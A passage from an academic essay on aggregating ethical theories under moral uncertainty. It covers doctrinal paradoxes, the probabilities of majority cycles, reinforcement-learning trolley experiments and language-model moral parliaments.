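The theories in the case of the council that stops benefits don't fit this pattern. They would if T3 allowed coercion when nobody could reasonably reject it, so that coercion was not always wrong under T3.

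| | This is coercion | Coercion is always wrong | This is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 (0.35) | yes | yes | yes |
| T1 (0.40) | yes | no | no |
| T3 (0.25) | no | no | no |
| Credence in "yes" | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In each column, the "yes" answers are all above the "no" answers, so the theories are aligned. The majority agrees with T1, the middle theory, on every proposition, so its verdicts can't contradict each other. If the credence split exactly in half between two neighbouring theories, the vote would leave open whatever those two disagreed about.

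Dietrich and List point out an even simpler safeguard, which applies when the only propositions at issue are a principle, one premise and the conclusion that follows from them. If nobody rejects the principle, everyone who accepts the premise also accepts the conclusion, so a majority for the premise means a majority for the conclusion. The safeguard fails with two premises, as in the hospital case, where all the theories shared the same doctrine about permissible acts and the majorities still contradicted it.

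People can sometimes reach alignment by agreeing on what divides them. List suggests a scale from most liberal to most conservative, on which each proposition has a point where acceptance changes to rejection. Ethical theories might line up by how much sacrifice they demand, or by how strictly they forbid harming people. List also shows that if two sets of questions have no basic propositions in common, majority voting is safe when the theories line up within each set, even if their order differs between the sets.

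Alignment guarantees consistent majorities, but majorities can be consistent without it, so failing to find a suitable line doesn't prove that a contradiction will follow. The person can check by taking the votes. She shouldn't drop theories to make the rest line up, because her choice of which to drop would determine which theory ends up in the middle, and the middle theory determines the verdict.

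## How often the failures occur

How often a morally uncertain person meets these failures depends on her theories and on the choices she faces. A first estimate comes from supposing that the theories rank the options at random. With three theories and three options, a majority cycle then arises in 1 case in 18:

1. Each theory has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations.
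2. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One ranking can agree with at most two of these results, and each result needs at least two theories behind it. So each theory must agree with exactly two results, and each result must have exactly two supporters. This happens only if one theory ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB.
3. Three theories can share out those rankings in six ways, and the opposite cycle adds another six. That makes 12 combinations out of 216, or 5.6 per cent.

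The count is the same for credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, since any two of the theories still have a majority.

Cycles become slightly more likely with more voters. They occur in 6.9 per cent of cases with five equal voters and approach 8.8 per cent with very many. In that limit, a given option beats both others with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. (The 1/3 is the correlation between a voter ranking A above B and ranking A above C.) Only one option can beat both others, so the probability that some option does is three times this, about 91.2 per cent, and the remaining cases are cycles. A parliament of a hundred delegates representing only three theories stays well below this limit, at 5.6 per cent, because delegates of the same theory vote together.

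### More premises and more voters

The doctrinal paradox is more likely than a cycle in the simplest case. Suppose an act is permissible only if it meets two conditions, and each of three theories is equally likely to accept or reject each condition. The theories' judgments can combine in 64 ways. The paradox arises only when one theory accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, which happens in six of the 64.

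With k conditions and three theories, the chance of a failure is 2⁻ᵏ − 3 × 4⁻ᵏ + 2 × 8⁻ᵏ. The first term is the chance that each condition gets a majority, and the other two together subtract the chance that at least two theories accept all the conditions.

| Conditions | Three theories | Very many independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4% | 25% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 6.3% |

The chance falls as conditions are added only because random voters seldom give every condition a majority. If each theory instead accepts each condition with probability 0.6, the chance rises from 12 per cent with two conditions to 15 per cent with three.

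List showed in 2005 that as the number of independent voters grows, the probability of the paradox approaches 1 if each voter is more likely than not to accept each of two conditions, but less likely than not to accept both. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability approaches 0. At 0.6 for each condition, a voter accepts both with probability 0.36, and 101 voters produce the paradox about 96 per cent of the time. At 0.75, a voter accepts both with probability 0.56, so the paradox becomes less and less likely as the group gets large. This result matters more for systems that pool many people's judgments than for a person with three theories.

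The same counting method gives rough figures for other failures. The figures in the table are for three theories that judge at random, where any two together form a majority.

| Failure | Chance |
|---|---|
| Of three options, the one with the most first places loses to both others | 1 in 18 |
| Of four options, none beats all the others | 1 in 9 |
| Of four options, a dominated one wins under some order of pairwise votes | 1 in 96 |
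| The same, when the order is also random | 1 in 1,152 |
| Premise-based voting on three conditions permits what every theory forbids | about 1 in 85 |
| Separate votes on three questions select the package that every theory ranks last | about 1 in 3,700 |

The third row is the flood case with the slower contractor. Three theories can rank four options in 13,824 ways, and 144 of these have that pattern. So the failures that are clearly mistakes are much rarer than cycles, at least when nobody is choosing the agenda.

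### Theories that don't judge at random

Ethical theories don't rank options at random, so the random model can overestimate or underestimate how often cycles occur. Theories often agree, since most of them condemn pointless cruelty and approve of easy rescues, and agreement prevents cycles. If two of the three theories rank the options identically half the time and are otherwise independent, the chance of a cycle falls from 5.6 to 2.8 per cent. Cycles are also impossible when T2's ranking is the exact reverse of T1's, because T3 then decides every pairwise vote and the result is T3's own ranking.

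But people usually need an aggregation rule only when their theories recommend different things, and cycles are more likely in those cases. Of the 216 combinations, 48 give each theory a different favourite, and 12 of those 48 produce cycles. So if a person knows that her three theories have different favourites, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 4. If the theories also have three different least favourites, a cycle is certain.

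The random figure is therefore probably too high for moral choices in general and too low for those a person would take to a moral parliament. The estimate for the doctrinal paradox has a similar bias, because a doctrine often has conditions that most acts meet, and the paradox is more likely when each condition has fairly broad support.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

The first experiments with trained agents date from 2020. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids in which a runaway trolley was about to hit between 1 and 10 people. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only those harmed by the agent's own action.

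They compared two rules. Under Nash voting, each theory has a limited number of votes to cast for or against actions, and learns to cast them to its own advantage. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. Under variance voting, a theory can't vote tactically, because its votes are set by its scores. The scores are rescaled so that both theories have the same average variance over all the situations the agent meets.

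One experiment offered a compromise.

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley. The theory with more credence, however slight its lead, put its whole voting budget on its preferred option and won. Variance voting chose the diversion when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X grew. Nash voting sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced, so its usual failure to compromise came partly from tactical voting.

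Nash voting was also insensitive to the stakes in a simpler problem, where the agent could only do nothing or divert the trolley towards one person. The theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10. When the agent faced two such problems in a row, with one voting budget for both, the theories learned to save votes for the second if little was at stake in the first. Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single problem, because it used many situations to scale each theory's preferences.

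Variance voting's choices depended on irrelevant options, the other fault described earlier. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

Ecoffet and Lehman also found an agent choosing a dominated course of action in a version where it had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Lying and then not pushing is no better than doing nothing according to utilitarianism, and worse according to deontology, so it is dominated in the weaker sense, like Jane's foie gras. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push. The utilitarian part of the agent estimated the value of the lie as if it would also control the next step, so it voted strongly for lying and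 then lost the vote on pushing. When Ecoffet and Lehman based each theory's estimates on what the whole agent would actually do next, the dominated outcome almost disappeared. They attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

A different kind of cycle appears in an example worked out on paper. Two theories have equal credence, and the agent's first action determines which situations it meets later. If the agent takes one action, the resulting scales favour the other, and if it switches, they favour the first again, so the learning method never settles. Majority cycles couldn't occur in the experiments, because with only two theories the one with more credence wins every vote.

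Ecoffet and Lehman also reject rules that pick a theory at random in proportion to its credence. Suppose a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours an action that is disastrous according to the other theories. The chance of picking that theory is small in any one decision, but an agent that draws a theory at every step has a 63 per cent chance of taking the action at least once in a thousand steps, if the option stays open.

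These experiments don't measure how often the failures occur in real decisions. The results map which action wins at each combination of credence and X, and each map comes from a single training run. For unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the map they judged closest to equilibrium. The experiments show that a trained agent can end up with a dominated outcome, and they identify one cause.

### The Moral Machine data and theory-trained models

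*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) used answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers took the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas. They defined six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological, and estimated each respondent's credence in a principle from how many of that person's choices fitted it. They then filled a parliament of 100 delegates in proportion to the credences, and compared the Borda rule, majority voting and My Favourite Theory by how many of the six principles each verdict respected or violated.

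The Borda rule seemed to do well on average, but the results varied by about one principle either way. Kuilman and colleagues declined to call it significantly better because they thought a comparison that depended so much on how they had formalised the principles would be misleading. They were right to be cautious, because two of the principles, minimising deaths among all sentient beings and minimising human deaths, give the same answer whenever no animals are involved, so a tally of principles can count the same consideration twice.

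The study couldn't have found a cycle, because each dilemma had only two options. With two options, the Borda rule is just a majority vote in which indifferent delegates abstain, so the study couldn't show the rule's distinctive merits and faults. Kuilman and colleagues also don't report whether any rule chose an option that was worse on some principles and better on none. My Favourite Theory could choose such an option when the favourite principle was indifferent.

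Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, tried expected choiceworthiness instead. They trained one language model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, one for deontology and one for virtue ethics, and gave the three equal credence. On a test of everyday moral judgments, the models were right 76.5, 71.5 and 77.1 per cent of the time, and the combination 82.3 per cent. That is close to the 84.5 per cent that three independent judges with those accuracies would reach by majority vote, so the models seem to have made fairly different mistakes.

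That is encouraging about accuracy in easy cases. But Takeshita and colleagues didn't test the system on moral dilemmas, where the theories would disagree, and they report no check for dominated, cyclic or contradictory results. They also rescaled the scores over only the options being compared, the version of rescaling that can produce cycles.

### Parliaments in software

The way current AI systems combine moral views is often hidden. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish three problems: combining morally relevant considerations, combining views under uncertainty, and combining different people's judgments. They argue that developers who rely on people's judgments only move the other two problems elsewhere, often into a learned model.

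An example is a system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. One consideration favours removing it and two favour keeping it. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If one consideration against an option is enough to rule it out, neither option is permissible.

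Baum and Slavkovik offer a conceptual analysis, so they give no frequencies. Their point about hidden aggregation suggests why failures may be hard to count. A model that learns a single score for each answer can't rank answers in a circle, even if majorities of the people who trained it did. Its output shows no cycle, but its ranking still contradicts one of those majorities. Szabo and Modgil prove that dominated options can win under some rules, but they don't estimate how often either.

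The Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities, which is open to inspection, uses delegates for different moral views to divide a charitable budget among projects. Its guide describes the available rules but does not test them. According to the guide, plurality voting can select an option that would lose to every other option in pairwise votes, and bargains between delegates are somewhat rare in the tool because a compromise project usually has to be more than half as good as each side's favourite.

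One of the tool's shortcuts can produce a dominated result. To save computation, its Borda rule compares only allocations that give everything to one project, although the tool assumes by default that extra money does less and less good. Suppose one view values projects a and b at 10 and 8, another values them at 8 and 10, and both multiply each value by the square root of the project's share of the money. Giving everything to a scores 10 on the first view and 8 on the second. An even split, which the rule leaves out, scores 12.7 on both.

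Among recent projects that use language models, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* comes closest to the procedure that Newberry and Ord describe. Its six delegates include a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist and the Cosmic Host, which stands for norms of cooperation between agents who can't affect one another. The project varied the Cosmic Host's voting weight from 0 to 90 per cent and turned the results into written constitutions. It then tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 30 scenarios to see whether a constitution can steer a model towards the Cosmic Host's reasoning. Changes in the models' choices show whether it can, but not whether the parliament's own verdicts were dominated or inconsistent.

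*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) has language-model agents negotiate over how to allocate resources among patients. The ethical frameworks range from maximising good outcomes to respecting entitlements, and some runs include an agent instructed to discriminate. The experiments measure how the final allocation changes, how much one agent revises its proposals, and how much its arguments influence the other. None of these measures would detect an allocation that every framework ranks below another.

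Two studies of debate without delegates for theories bear on whether such delegates would be reliable:

- In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models discuss everyday conflicts from an online forum and choose among five verdicts. As its title says, the format of the exchange affects the judgment, so a parliament of models could be sensitive to procedure even with a fair voting rule.
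- *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models' ratings of moral decisions when they judge alone and after a group discussion. If delegates drift towards utilitarianism as they talk, a rights-based theory with 0.35 of the seats may end up with less than 0.35 of the influence.

In both designs, models converge on one verdict or rating, and neither design tests for majority cycles between theories. The Uehiro Oxford Institute has published an account of another system, ADEPT, which simulates an ethical deliberation instead of asking one large model for a verdict. ADEPT is meant to show which arguments were rejected and how the choice of participants affects the deliberation. Rerunning a deliberation with different participants would also be a useful check on a parliament, although it would show instability rather than domination.

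Among these trials, only Ecoffet and Lehman's clearly reports a dominated outcome, and it gives no rate. Measuring a rate would not be difficult, but it would take a fair number of decisions. A parliament's designers could record each delegate's full ranking before the discussion, compare every pair of options, and check whether every delegate prefers the same alternative to the winner. If rankings were random, 30 three-option decisions would have an 82 per cent chance of including at least one majority cycle. But if a dominated option could win in only 1 decision in 96, 30 decisions would have just a 27 per cent chance of including such a case, and it would take nearly 290 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.
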